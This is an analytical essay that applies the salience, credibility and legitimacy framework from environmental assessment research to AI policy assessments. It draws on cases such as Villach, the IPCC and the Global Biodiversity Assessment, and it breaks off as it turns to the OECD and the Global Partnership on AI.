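# Salience, credibility and legitimacy: do they explain which AI assessments shape policy?

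## What the framework says: salience, credibility, legitimacy and boundary work

Governments mostly cannot work out for themselves what artificial intelligence (AI) can do and what might go wrong with it, so they ask experts to gather the evidence. Many bodies have done this over the past decade, including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, and the Global Partnership on AI (the Partnership), which brings governments and outside experts together. Authorities in the United States and Britain have also commissioned their own studies. In May 2024 a group of scientists led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published an interim edition of the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, such as writing, coding and analysing images.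 The UN General Assembly has since appointed forty experts to an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel). Some of this work has made its way into the text of laws, but governments have responded little to other parts of it.

One possible explanation comes from research on the environment. Around 2000, a team of researchers, several of them at Harvard, compared scientific assessments of climate change, acid rain, biodiversity and similar problems, and asked why some had changed what governments did while others had no visible effect. They concluded that an assessment influences its intended users only if those users find it relevant to their decisions (salience), scientifically sound (credibility) and fairly produced (legitimacy). Much of this is common sense, but it also has a less obvious implication, which is that an assessment can fail by falling short on one count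 even if it does very well on the other two.

### Assessment, influence and policy traction

In *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), Clark, Mitchell and Cash define an assessment as a formal, public effort to gather selected knowledge in a form meant to be useful for decisions. "Formal" means only that an outsider can easily tell who took part, who issued the result and what was produced. The knowledge may be new research or a summary of existing research. Because an assessment must be public, a confidential briefing for a minister is not one, even if it is very influential. The decision makers include companies, laboratories and campaigning organisations as well as governments.

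This definition is unclear in some cases. A body that gathers evidence may also draft principles or legal definitions, and a parliament can copy one of those legal definitions into a statute without reading the evidence. It is arguable whether the assessment then influenced the statute, and the answer affects how the record of some AI bodies looks.

Influence is harder to define. Clark and colleagues first took an assessment to have influence if it led governments to adopt policies or behave in ways they otherwise would not have. They came to think this too narrow, because earlier studies of environmental politics had shown that science often works indirectly and slowly, and that an analyst who watches only policy will miss much of its effect. So they looked for change in what the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith call an issue domain, the arena in which people with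 different beliefs and policy preferences try to deal with a shared problem. An issue domain includes the participants, with their goals, interests, beliefs, strategies and resources; the institutions that shape their dealings; the framings and agenda through which they discuss the problem; and their policies and behaviour.

Any difference in the domain before and after an assessment may reflect the assessment's influence. But elections, scandals, new technology and swings of public attention also change the domain during that time, so the analyst has to separate the changes the assessment caused from those that would have happened anyway.

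Whether an assessment has had influence depends on how broadly influence is defined. Suppose officials in a finance ministry review drafts of an AI assessment, get worried, and persuade their minister to set up a three-person unit on the subject. No law or policy has changed, so the assessment has had no influence on the narrow definition, but it has on the wide one, which counts changes in the participants, their beliefs and their resources. The wide definition is surely closer to how science gets into politics. It is also much harder to apply, because few documents record what people believe, and a researcher determined to find influence can nearly always find somebody who changed their mind.

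A cruder measure, policy traction, is more practical for comparing AI assessments. It means documented use of an assessment in policy, and it has three grades. The lowest is a mention in a government paper, a minister's speech or a parliamentary debate. The middle grade is a change of agenda or framing, in which officials take up a new subject or start describing one in the assessment's terms, and there is documentary evidence linking the shift to the assessment. The highest is a traceable change in a text or decision, such as a statutory clause with wording that its drafters took from the assessment.

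This is a working measure devised for the AI cases, and it is not established in the environmental research. It can both miss influence and overstate it. It misses the finance ministry's new unit unless somebody wrote down where the idea came from. A mention is also weak evidence of influence, because an official who has already made a decision can cite a respectable report to support it. Even at the top grade, the drafters might have written much the same clause without the assessment.

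### Three judgements

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) introduces the three attributes through a series of caricatures. The problem of salience is illustrated by a scientist and a decision maker, each in an institution with its own rules and habits. The scientist tends to study whatever colleagues find interesting and tractable, while the decision maker has a particular choice to make. Unless the two talk, the scientist can't know which questions need answers, and the decision maker will probably have no use for the answers that arrive.

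Credibility starts to matter when a second scientist, perhaps from another discipline or another part of the world, contradicts the first. Both address the right question, so the decision maker must choose whom to believe and will go with whoever seems more plausible. Legitimacy becomes a problem once there are several decision makers who want different things. It then matters who framed the problem, whose concerns were included and which options the experts examined. A decision maker who thinks the others rigged the process may well reject the findings, however relevant and sound they are.

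Salience is a user's judgement that the information bears on a decision the user faces, at the right time and scale. Information can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Farmers need to know when the rains will start as well as how much rain to expect. A national average is no help to a district official. A legislator with a vote in June is not helped by an excellent report published in September, or by one published three years earlier, when the subject was on nobody's agenda.

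Credibility is a user's judgement that the information meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. Most users cannot apply such standards themselves, and a minister will not rerun an experiment on a language model, so they judge "by proxy", as Cash and colleagues put it. They look at the procedure, and discount the results if they think interests rather than science determined them. They also look at who took part, because well-known experts lend credibility to what they sign, and at which organisation produced the work, because organisations build a reputation over time by getting things right. Open disagreement among scientists damages credibility, and people who dislike an assessment's implications have an incentive to draw attention to it.

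Legitimacy is a user's judgement that the people behind the assessment worked fairly and took account of the concerns of those affected. Users consider who took part and who did not, how the organisers made that choice, and how they produced, checked and distributed the information. Cash and colleagues stress the divide between rich and poor countries. Officials in a developing country may find an assessment both relevant and scientifically sound but still ignore it because they believe nobody considered their concerns. Clark and colleagues take up a similar argument from international relations, that national policymakers tend to assume other governments release information to gain an advantage. Policymakers are therefore suspicious of assessments from abroad at first, and a fair procedure is one of the few things that can reduce that suspicion.

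Salience, credibility and legitimacy are judgements that particular people make by their own criteria, so the same report can pass with one audience and fail with another. A state geological survey's study of an aquifer may convince state officials, who know that the survey employs the best geologists and had peers review the work, but fail to convince local landowners, who think the geologists do not understand conditions on their land. Calling an assessment credible is incomplete without saying who finds it credible. Influence therefore varies by audience too, and an assessment can have a great deal of influence on one government and none on another.

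Cash and colleagues note, however, that people more readily find information salient, credible or legitimate when others already do. An early endorsement by a few respected governments might therefore do more for an assessment than its contents. This makes it harder to explain uptake by the three attributes. If governments think well of an assessment partly because other governments have used it, their judgement is partly a result of uptake.

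A second complication is that users judge credibility and legitimacy by some of the same evidence, although the two attributes are different. They judge credibility partly by who took part and whether interests swayed the results, and legitimacy by who took part and whether the process was free of bias. Cash and colleagues say explicitly that the attributes are not mutually exclusive. When an official complains that "the panel was stacked", it may be impossible to say whether credibility or legitimacy has failed.

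### Why the process counts for more than the report

In the Harvard project, Clark and colleagues first expected that the content of reports and the ties between their writers and users would explain most of the variation in influence. They were especially interested in credibility. Midway through, they reviewed their first cases and changed their approach, because they decided that in almost every case the report had been the wrong thing to look at. It was the visible part of a longer social process in which scientists, officials and other interested parties gather data, argue, explain things to one another and learn. The influence seemed to come from that process, both before and after publication.

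The change stems from a disagreement about how officials decide. In the textbook version, a decision maker knows what the problem is, asks scientists a clear question, and uses the answer to pick the best option. If officials worked this way, an assessment would be a report, and one could judge it by reading it. In the rival version, which goes back to the work of Herbert Simon and Charles Lindblom, decision makers are short of time and knowledge, settle for what is good enough and muddle through. They often do not know at the start what they need to ask, and work it out through repeated dealings with the experts. An official who has spent a year arguing over drafts will understand the conclusions, and have some stake in them, well before the report is published.

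A reader therefore cannot tell why a government used one of two AI assessments just by comparing their texts. The reader also needs to know who commissioned each assessment, who took part, who could change the text, and what the government was busy with at the time.

### Thresholds, tensions and complementarities

Cash and colleagues argue that salience, credibility and legitimacy each have a threshold. If an assessment falls below an audience's threshold for any one of them, that audience rejects or ignores it, however well it does on the other two. They describe as a classic case the careful, fair-minded scientific effort that decision makers ignore because it has no bearing on their concerns. This happened to the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s, because the governments that were its main intended audience had little interest in the questions it addressed. *From regional climate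 models to usable information*, a 2024 paper on climate modelling, similarly proposes that information is usable if it is salient enough, credible enough and legitimate enough.

Thresholds differ between issues and can shift as an issue develops, so fairness and relevance may be critical at one stage and scientific authority at another. The organisers of the first US national climate assessment roughly followed this pattern, convening regional groups early to help set the agenda and leaving the more selective expert analysis for later. In *Information as Influence*, Clark, Mitchell and colleagues (2002) identify the tools available to an assessment's organisers: the rules on who participates, how to frame the problem, and scope and content.

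A measure that raises salience, credibility or legitimacy often lowers one of the other two, though it sometimes raises it instead. Organisers therefore cannot simply increase each attribute separately. Cash and colleagues describe these interactions for each pair of attributes.

Efforts to make an assessment more salient can raise or lower its credibility, and efforts to make it more credible can likewise raise or lower its salience. An organiser who wants a more relevant assessment brings decision makers in early, so that the experts answer the right questions. Outsiders may then suspect that politics has tainted the science, which lowers credibility. But the decision makers may also know things the experts do not, such as local conditions, which makes the findings more believable. An organiser can protect credibility by separating scientists from decision makers, but the scientists then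 lose touch with the decision and the assessment becomes less salient. If the organiser instead seeks credibility by recruiting from more disciplines, salience may rise, because people with different training ask different questions, some of which users will care about.

Inviting more decision makers to make an assessment more salient has an uncertain effect on its legitimacy. Those invited are likely to think better of the process, but others may object to their inclusion and regard the assessment as less legitimate. Efforts to increase legitimacy can likewise raise or lower salience. When organisers widen participation for the sake of fairness, the new participants bring new concerns, and the subject can drift until the original users no longer recognise their problem in it. But if the new participants are themselves decision makers, they may pull the work closer to what they have to decide.

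International bodies have the most trouble balancing credibility and legitimacy. An assessment can look authoritative if it admits only leading specialists and keeps out officials, sceptics and people from outside the mainstream, but the people left out, and those who identify with them, will tend to see the process as closed. Including every interested party carries the opposite risk, because the assessment can then look like a negotiated text. Yet credibility and legitimacy can also increase together. When an assessment dominated by scientists from rich countries adds scientists from poor ones, it may gain knowledge it lacked, which helps credibility, and a broader sense of ownership, which helps legitimacy. Cash and colleagues think it can also gain salience, because the new participants ask questions that matter in their countries.

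Nearly all these effects come from one decision, whom to include and at what stage. The scheme is therefore a good guide to what to look for in a given case, but it is weak at predicting outcomes. For every pair of attributes, it lists a way for the second to increase and a way for it to decrease, and which one happens depends on details the scheme doesn't specify.

### Boundary work and boundary organisations

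The tensions are sharpest at the line between the people who produce knowledge and the people who act on it. Scholars of science call drawing and managing this line "boundary work". The sociologist Thomas Gieryn argued that people create the separation between science and the rest of life, in particular settings and with particular interests in view, rather than finding it in nature. Sheila Jasanoff, who studied scientists as advisers to regulators, applied this idea to policy. She argued that scientists have to impose their own boundary between science and policy to strengthen their authority as experts.

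Cash and colleagues add that politicians also want a boundary, because their authority rests on representing people and it would look odd if experts made the choices. But scientists who hope to be useful need to know what the decisions are, and politicians need to know what the scientists have found. In assessments, boundary work means keeping the two sides separate enough for both to retain their authority while they still exchange information.

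Communication between experts and decision makers is difficult partly because they have different standards. *Volcano alert level systems*, a study of how scientists communicate with the authorities during volcanic crises, draws on the Harvard team's work to show that the two groups differ over what makes evidence reliable, an argument convincing and a procedure fair, and over how to describe uncertainty. Differences over evidence and argument affect credibility, and differences over procedure affect legitimacy. Differences over uncertainty can harm salience, credibility or legitimacy, since a range of probabilities that seems honest to a scientist may seem to an official like a refusal to answer.

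The political scientist David Guston developed the idea of the boundary organisation, a body that stands between scientists and decision makers and is more than a go-between because it answers to both. Cash and colleagues give the example of agricultural advisers in Nebraska. A locally elected board hires the advisers, but they must also satisfy a department of the state university. An adviser who served only the farmers or only the university would be in trouble with the other. Because advisers have to take both sides' concerns seriously, both sides have reason to trust them, and Cash and colleagues regard this double accountability as a main source of legitimacy.

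In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), Cash and colleagues give such a body three functions: communication, translation and mediation. The two sides have to communicate repeatedly and in both directions, so that users can say what they need before the work is finished. *Achieving Conservation Science that Bridges the Knowledge–Action Boundary* recommends communicating throughout the research, and mentions joint fact-finding, in which the interested parties help to produce the knowledge, as one way to do so.

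Translation deals with language. Jargon saves time among specialists but shuts out everyone else, and translating it literally is often not enough. Climate forecasters in southern Africa, for example, struggled to present probabilities in a form that farmers could use. A user who understands how the experts reached a finding has some basis for judging it and doesn't have to rely wholly on proxies.

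Mediation is the most delicate of these functions because it deals with conflicts of interest. In Cash and colleagues' account, a good mediator makes the boundary selectively porous, letting users' questions through to the scientists but keeping out pressure over the answers. Decision makers then have a strong say in what the assessment is about and little or none in what it finds, which is the closest the framework comes to a remedy for the tensions described above. The parties have to negotiate where questions end and pressure begins, and a government that dislikes a finding is likely to present its objection as a question.

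Scientists and policymakers can be helped to work together by a boundary object, which is something both sides can use for their own purposes without having to agree on what it is for. Examples include maps, models, forecasts and assessment reports. A scientist can value a report as a summary of the state of knowledge, and an official can value it as support for a budget request. *Applying gene flow science to environmental policy needs* gives risk assessment as an example, because it follows a procedure that policymakers already know and accept.

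The functions of boundary work matter more than what the body performing them is called. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* applies the idea to WHO's own staff, who help scientists agree on the state of knowledge and then help decision makers consider it. It judges the results by quality, relevance and legitimacy, which correspond to credibility, salience and legitimacy. The equivalent staff for an AI assessment are its secretariat, who may affect the outcome more than the well-known experts named on the cover. In later research on agricultural science, *Boundary Work for Sustainable Development*, Clark, Tomich and colleagues found several distinct kinds of boundary work and concluded that each needs its own arrangements for participation and accountability.

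### The claim as a condition

The central claim can now take a more exact form. Let *a* be an audience, say the digital ministry of some country. Write S(*a*), C(*a*) and L(*a*) for the salience, credibility and legitimacy that this audience attributes to an assessment, and s(*a*), c(*a*) and l(*a*) for its thresholds. Then:

*If the assessment influences a, then S(a) ≥ s(a), C(a) ≥ c(a) and L(a) ≥ l(a).*

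Clark and colleagues describe reaching the thresholds as necessary for influence, "but not sufficient". A ministry may find an assessment relevant, sound and fair and still do nothing with it, because the minister has already committed to another course or because officials believe the other governments involved respond only to power. The condition also does not rank assessments that reach all three thresholds.

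An example with invented numbers shows how the condition works. Suppose the ministry scores assessments from 0 to 10 on each attribute, with thresholds of 5 for salience, 6 for credibility and 5 for legitimacy. An international panel is considering three ways to write its report. In the first, scientists write it alone, and the ministry finds the science excellent but resents having had no say. In the second, governments take part in the drafting and can change the wording of the findings. The ministry then thinks the process very fair but has some doubts about the results. In the third, governments help to choose the questions and comment on drafts, but the scientists decide the final text.

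| Way of drafting | Salience (needs 5) | Credibility (needs 6) | Legitimacy (needs 5) | Sum | Clears every threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists write alone | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | No, legitimacy falls short |
| Governments can change the findings | 7 | 5 | 8 | 20 | No, credibility falls short |
| Governments comment, scientists decide | 7 | 7 | 6 | 20 | Yes |

Giving governments a say over the findings raises legitimacy from 4 to 8, well above its threshold, but lowers credibility from 8 to 5, below its threshold. The panel is still ignored, now because its credibility is too low rather than its legitimacy.

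Treating the framework as a list of good qualities and adding up their scores would hide all of this. The total rises from 19 to 20, so the change looks like a modest improvement. If the ministry required only a total of 16, the sum of its three thresholds, all three versions would pass, and the second and third would be equally good. Adding the scores lets a surplus of credibility make up for a shortfall in legitimacy, but on the threshold reading each quality must meet its own threshold, so only the third version has any chance of influence.

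A panel with more than one audience may be unable to satisfy them all. A second ministry, in a country that has had bad experiences with expert panels run by others, might give the same scores but require only 5 for credibility and 7 for legitimacy. The second version would meet all of this ministry's thresholds, but the third would not. None of the three versions could then influence both ministries, so the panel would have to find a fourth or decide which ministry it most wants to reach.

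In its strict form, the condition is slightly stronger than what Cash and colleagues wrote. They say that information that lacks credibility is "likely to be ignored", and that there is a high probability that users who see the process as unfair will not use the information. Both statements allow for exceptions. The strict version is still the better one to work with, because it makes clear what would count against the framework. The evidence would be an assessment that changed a government's decision even though that government thought it irrelevant, unsound or unfair. An assessment that everybody admired but nobody used would not count against the framework, because the condition was never supposed to be sufficient.

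To recognise such a case, one needs to know where the thresholds lie, and the framework does not specify this. Cash and colleagues state that their point is only that thresholds exist, and that they have yet to find a successful formula for balancing the three attributes. They give no threshold values and no procedure for measuring them. Clark and colleagues are also modest about the whole scheme, and their book puts forward propositions for others to test. The obvious danger is that failures will be explained in hindsight. Whenever an assessment fails, it is easy to find an attribute on which somebody thought it weak and declare that this attribute was below the threshold.

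Avoiding this requires finding out what users thought of an assessment separately from whether they used it, rather than guessing their views from its design. *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy*, a study of how policy experiments influence political decision makers, shows how wrong such guesses can be. The researchers predicted that one type, "advocacy experiments", would score high on salience (above 4) and low on credibility and legitimacy (below 3). The actual scores were 3.8, 4.2 and 3.9 respectively, so all three predictions were wrong. These scores are average judgements, and do not show the score at which a policymaker would have stopped listening. For AI assessments, the nearest equivalent to these scores is what governments said about an assessment in consultations, speeches and negotiations, ideally before they had decided whether to act on it.

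## What environmental assessments showed, and what critics of the framework say

The Harvard team built its framework from case studies, and critics have since argued about how much those cases can support. Clark and colleagues began without a hypothesis. Each researcher took a case and tried to explain why an assessment had or had not mattered, starting from earlier scholarship and practitioners' experience. Halfway through, the team settled on salience, credibility and legitimacy, and the researchers went back to their cases to look for those three judgements. The book has nine case studies, two on the international agenda, four on national governments and three on local users such as farmers. In some, the researchers started from an assessment and looked for its effects, while in others they started from a group of decision makers and asked which assessments, if any, had reached them.

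The team picked its cases for variety because it wanted to develop propositions, not test them. That is a reasonable way to begin on a subject that few people had studied comparatively, but it limits what the cases can prove. Someone who goes back to a case to look for salience, credibility and legitimacy will probably find them. The cases are also not a representative sample, so they cannot show how often assessments fail for lack of legitimacy, for example, or succeed without it. Most of the local studies are not about global assessments. The team included them to look more closely at how information travels between levels of government.

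### A report its readers had not asked for

In November 1995 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) presented the Global Biodiversity Assessment to the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity. More than 1,500 scientists had contributed to the report, which ran to over 1,000 pages. *From Science to Policy* (Cash and Clark, 2001) reports that reviewers were mostly positive, and one wrote that it was widely accepted as the state of the art. But the convention's members largely ignored it, and one of the scientists involved said it "sank like a lead balloon". The members did not use it to set their agenda or to plan conservation at home, and some governments, especially in developing countries, were hostile to it.

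The organisers had deliberately kept the work independent of the treaty to protect the science from politics. This probably helped its credibility, but it also cut the scientists off from the people they were writing for. One reviewer complained that too much of the report had no relevance to policy at any level. Another critic said, "The scientific community just decided we needed this and did it", a complaint about fairness as much as relevance. Cash and colleagues use the case as their example of failed salience, but legitimacy seems to have failed too, so the case cannot show that low salience alone is enough to make an assessment fail.

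Politics, rather than either attribute, may explain the failure. Some of the treaty's members refused to accept any outside scientific assessment at the time, so a more relevant report might have made no difference to them. Cash and Clark contrast this with a 1985 ozone assessment, which came out when the main negotiators were looking for an authoritative account of the science.

### Villach: similar science, different result

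In October 1985, 89 scientists from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria, to assess how carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases affect the climate. UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the International Council of Scientific Unions sponsored the meeting. Within about three years, climate change had moved from scientific conferences to the agendas of heads of government, and many accounts give Villach much of the credit. In her chapter of the Harvard book, Wendy Torrance asks why this assessment changed the debate when earlier ones had not. She considers both its content and its political context and, according to Clark and colleagues, treats the context as more important.

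*The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change* (Franz 1997), an earlier paper from the same project, compares Villach's findings with those of its predecessors. The science had barely changed. The Villach scientists estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius, the same range that a US National Academy of Sciences report had given in 1979. But their advice was new. In 1980, a meeting convened by the same three organisations had called a plan for managing carbon dioxide premature and asked for more research. The 1985 meeting urged governments to take future warming into account in their policies and raised the possibility of a treaty.

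Franz gives several reasons for the change. Counting other gases, such as methane, brought forward the date when the combined effect would equal a doubling of carbon dioxide, possibly to 2030. Participants therefore began to see warming as a problem for their own lifetimes. A US report had made the same point about other gases in 1983 but had still advised caution. The scientists at Villach attended as individuals, so they did not have to defend a national position. Seven months before the meeting, governments had adopted a convention on the ozone layer, which made another treaty about the atmosphere look achievable.

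The organisers did little to publicise the results, which spread mostly through people such as Gordon Goodman, a participant who also advised the UN commission on environment and development chaired by Gro Harlem Brundtland. Several observers credit him with drafting the climate passages of the commission's widely read 1987 report, which rely almost entirely on the Villach findings. Those findings also informed a conference in Toronto in June 1988, which opened during an American heat wave and drew crowds of journalists. The Toronto delegates called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. They did not get that figure from the scientists, who had calculated in follow-up workshops that keeping warming to a tolerable rate could require cuts of up to 66%.

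Credibility cannot explain why Villach influenced policy more than earlier assessments, because the science was about equally good in 1980. Salience rose, but partly because the ozone treaty and the weather had changed what governments cared about.

The evidence on legitimacy is harder to reconcile with the framework. Officials from the US Department of Energy complained that the Villach group was unrepresentative and that government officials had not prepared the report. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department, however, favoured a climate convention. As a compromise, the United States supported an intergovernmental panel whose scientists would be nominated by their governments. The energy officials therefore changed their strategy in response to an assessment they considered improper. The team's wide definition of influence includes changes in strategy, so this looks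 like influence without legitimacy, and the threshold condition fails. A defender can reply that influence should mean acting on the findings, not provoking opposition. That is sensible, but it is narrower than the team's definition.

### The same knowledge in different places

Comparing how different audiences respond to the same assessment holds the report constant. Frank Biermann did this for the project by asking why global assessments of climate change and biodiversity had much less influence in India than in rich countries. *Big Science, Small Impacts -- in the South?* attributes their limited effect to factors including the low priority of global environmental problems on India's national agenda, a shortage of independent Indian research on them, and the small number of experts from developing countries who took part.

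Low priority is a problem of salience, and missing experts are a problem of legitimacy. The shortage of research is harder to classify. A government with few specialists of its own has trouble checking what foreign experts tell it, which may lower credibility. But it may also lack the capacity to turn a finding it believes into policy, and a higher opinion of the assessment would not fix that.

Cash and colleagues made a closer comparison using forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts rainfall across much of the world. In 1994 US agencies, the universities of Hawaii and Guam, and local water, farming and emergency agencies set up a centre to produce forecasts for Pacific islands affiliated with the United States. Its staff met regularly with the people who would use the forecasts and asked what they needed to know. Local managers supplied data on rainfall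 and streams, which let the centre make separate predictions for each side of an island. The managers could also stop taking part if the forecasts were useless, so the centre had to answer to them as well as to its American funders.

Local participation seems to have raised salience, credibility and legitimacy together. The forecasts dealt with decisions the managers faced, they drew on data the managers had collected, and everyone central to the issue took part.

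Southern Africa had no equivalent centre. An institute at Columbia University in New York had begun to fill part of that role, but it struggled as a foreign organisation without strong local partners. Many farmers got the forecasts too late and did not know how to interpret them, and some might not have been able to act on them anyway. The comparison makes a good case for boundary work, since both regions had access to the same kind of forecasting science, but it is weaker evidence for three separate thresholds. The regions also differed in wealth and in their ties to the United States, and when an information system has several weaknesses at once, it is impossible to tell which of them discouraged users.

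### What the IPCC's procedure buys and costs

The American compromise led to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which WMO and UNEP established in 1988. The panel assesses published literature and does no research of its own. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the panel's elected scientific leadership chooses among the nominees. Other experts comment on the authors' drafts first, followed by experts and governments together, and the authors have to respond to the comments.

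Each main report also has a short summary for policymakers, which governments approve line by line in a plenary session. Delegates must agree on every sentence, so governments can keep material out of the summary. The authors attend and can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters, which governments accept as a whole, without editing them.

This gives the assessment a good deal of legitimacy, because a government that has agreed to every sentence cannot easily say later that foreigners imposed the findings on it. The procedure also makes officials read the science closely. Riousset, Flachsland and Kowarsch (2017), in *Global environmental assessments*, asked participants in the IPCC's fifth assessment and in a UNEP assessment how such processes have effects, and described how the processes create or change personal contacts through which ideas can spread. This agrees with the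 Harvard team's view that much of an assessment's influence comes from producing it.

Involving governments takes time and, on some subjects, leads to content being removed. In 2014 governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from a summary on cutting emissions, although the information stayed in the full report. Cash and Clark had written in 2001 that parties can usually agree on questions about how emissions affect the environment, but have a much harder time agreeing on which policy options to examine or how to compare impacts, because the answers affect their interests.

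The panel's efforts to protect its credibility have also caused problems. Its founders gave priority to peer review and careful vetting of participants, and in the early years developing-country participants objected to the lack of scientists and perspectives from their countries. Cash and Clark report that the panel, to ensure expertise, admitted only experts with relevant peer-reviewed publications. For a time, this rule kept it from recruiting people to assess local impacts, because the practitioners who knew most about them did not publish in journals.

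An IPCC report can lead to legislation, but approving one does not commit a government to its conclusions. After the panel reported in 2018 on the effects of 1.5 degrees of warming, the British government asked its climate advisers to reconsider the country's emissions target in light of the findings, and in 2019 it wrote a target of net zero by 2050 into law. But two months after joining other governments in approving the report's summary line by line, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report.

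Governments nevertheless used a broadly similar model for biodiversity. In 2012, 17 years after ignoring the Global Biodiversity Assessment, they established the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services. *Knowing like a global expert organization*, which compares the two bodies, treats the founding of each as a "constitutional moment" in the relationship between scientific assessment and environmental policymaking.

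### Politics as a rival explanation

Some of the best evidence against an explanation based only on salience, credibility and legitimacy comes from the Harvard project itself. Stacy VanDeveer studied acid rain assessments, whose influence in Central and Eastern Europe grew over time. According to Clark and colleagues, he attributes this growth largely to changes in the region's wider politics rather than in the assessments. VanDeveer's *European Politics with a Scientific Face* suggests that the assessments may mainly have shown where the big players in European environmental politics intended to take policy. Officials in smaller or poorer countries concluded that they had better pay attention, and they didn't need an opinion about the chemistry to do so.

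Another case study supports the opposite conclusion. Liliana Andonova compared how people in Poland and Bulgaria responded to assessments commissioned by the European Union and the World Bank. Both countries were moving away from communism, but their responses differed. She attributes the difference to how the assessments were carried out, from data collection to the final reports.

A defender of the framework can also argue that it already accounts for political context. Cash and Clark say that salience, credibility and legitimacy depend on historical context and the characteristics of users, as well as on the design of the assessment. On this view, European politics changed what officials had to decide, which made the acid rain assessments more salient and therefore more influential.

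This may well be right, but it weakens the framework. If anything that makes a government pay attention counts as salience, influential assessments are salient almost by definition. The attributes would also be an intermediate step rather than the source of differences in influence, and an organiser who wanted more influence might do better to wait for a favourable moment than to redesign the process. To keep the two explanations separate, salience has to mean that the assessment's findings are relevant to a decision. News about what powerful neighbours want is then a political cause, even if it comes in a scientific report.

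### Circularity and measurement

The framework is open to a charge of circularity, because failures are easy to explain in hindsight. Eckley's *Designing effective assessments*, a report of a 2001 workshop, gives this charge some support. She explains that effective assessments are hard to define, so the project looked at ineffective ones and asked why they had failed. The reasons fell into three categories, from which the team derived credibility, salience and legitimacy. This is a good way to discover a pattern, but the fact that those failures fit the categories is no evidence for the theory, because the categories were derived from them. Interviews after the event add little evidence, because officials who used a report have every reason to describe it as sound and relevant.

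Some of the cases have evidence from before the outcome. The biodiversity treaty members who rejected outside assessments were judging who was entitled to conduct one, and a researcher can establish that without knowing what happened to the report. The US energy officials' objections to Villach are also on record. The explanation is circular only where the sole evidence of low salience or legitimacy is that nobody used the assessment.

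Separating the attributes is harder. In 2015 Ulrich Heink and colleagues argued in *Conceptualizing Credibility, Relevance and Legitimacy* that the three terms are ambiguous and difficult to apply in evaluations ("relevance" is their word for salience). The project's own publications support this, because they define salience in different ways. Eckley requires users to be aware of an assessment as well as to find it relevant, which is the usual condition. Cash and Clark include its perceived "value" to groups that might use it to promote a change in policy. The same report can therefore be salient under one definition and not under another. Under Cash and Clark's, a campaign group that uses an assessment to press for a law has found it salient almost by definition, which makes the explanation circular again.

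An evaluator can reduce the confusion by choosing one definition and asking users separate questions about relevance, soundness and fairness. But if the answers always rise and fall together, the three attributes may reflect a single attitude of trust or distrust. To show that each has its own threshold, researchers would need cases where users rated two of them highly and the third poorly. The environmental studies contain few clear examples of this.

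### Do policymakers think this way?

Academics developed most of the framework, and officials may not use its terms. Gemma Dunn and Matthew Laing tested this in 2017 by asking policymakers what they wanted from research. In *Policy-makers Perspectives on Credibility, Relevance and Legitimacy*, they proposed replacing the three attributes with applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility. Peter Tangney replied the same year in *What Use Is CRELE?*, which takes its title from the usual abbreviation for credibility, relevance and legitimacy.

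The two lists overlap more than they appear to. Applicability and timing are part of salience as the Harvard team defines it, and comprehensiveness may affect salience or credibility. Legitimacy is the main thing missing from the policymakers' list. Officials choosing among studies by their own country's researchers may take the fairness of the process for granted, while a delegate from a poor country reading a report by scientists from rich ones may not. People also do not always notice the standards they apply. Interviews about what officials want are therefore useful evidence about salience, but weaker evidence that officials would accept an assessment they thought had been rigged.

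Other critics have questioned the trade-offs. *Balancing Credibility, Relevance and Legitimacy*, a 2014 paper by Simo Sarkki and colleagues, describes four that recur in work between science and policy. Researchers have to divide their time between doing science and talking to policymakers. They must choose between a clear message and a complex one, and between a quick answer and a thorough one. They also have to decide how far to follow policymakers' demands and how far to raise issues that nobody has asked about. Organisers can ease some of these conflicts, for example by publishing a quick summary before the full report, or by employing staff to deal with officials so that scientists do not have to. The Pacific forecasting centre avoided another conflict by involving users in a way that also improved its data. Such measures need money and staff, so they often replace the original conflict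 with one over the budget.

### The defence, and the missing test

Cash and Belloy (2020), in *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World*, returned to the framework nearly two decades after Cash helped create it. They asked whether it still helps now that people expect more attention to equity, digital technology is changing quickly, and many public arguments take place in what they call a "post-truth world". They conclude that it does, but describe their explorations as tentative. They are defending the framework's usefulness, which is easier than showing that its central claim is true. As a checklist, it can help an organiser avoid mistakes even if audiences have no definite thresholds. Cash and Clark similarly conceded in 2001 that the attributes were at one level "little more than formalized common sense", but thought that so many assessments fail that formalising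 common sense might be worthwhile.

A more recent paper by Bennett, Reid and colleagues, *The future of Global Environmental Assessments*, looks back over the 20 years since the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a UN-backed study of the world's ecosystems. It credits global assessments with spreading new knowledge, influencing environmental policy, changing the course of science and advancing many careers. This is evidence that assessments can matter, but it does not show why the successful ones succeeded.

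For a proper test, researchers would have to collect several governments' opinions of an assessment when it came out, check later which governments had used it, and track elections, treaty negotiations and other events that might explain the result. The study of policy experiments did the first part, but published tests that link such opinions to later decisions are hard to find.

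## The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France were the first governments to try to build an IPCC for AI. In June 2018, just before Canada hosted that year's summit of the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron announced plans to create an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The Prime Minister of Canada published a proposed mandate, under which the panel would do analysis to guide AI policy and write reports and assessments at its members' request. This design was promising for salience because governments would choose the questions. A later draft, the Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), also asked participants to commit to ten shared values, from human rights to closing digital divides. The panel would therefore be a group of like-minded states as well as a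 scientific assessor.

### American resistance and a new name

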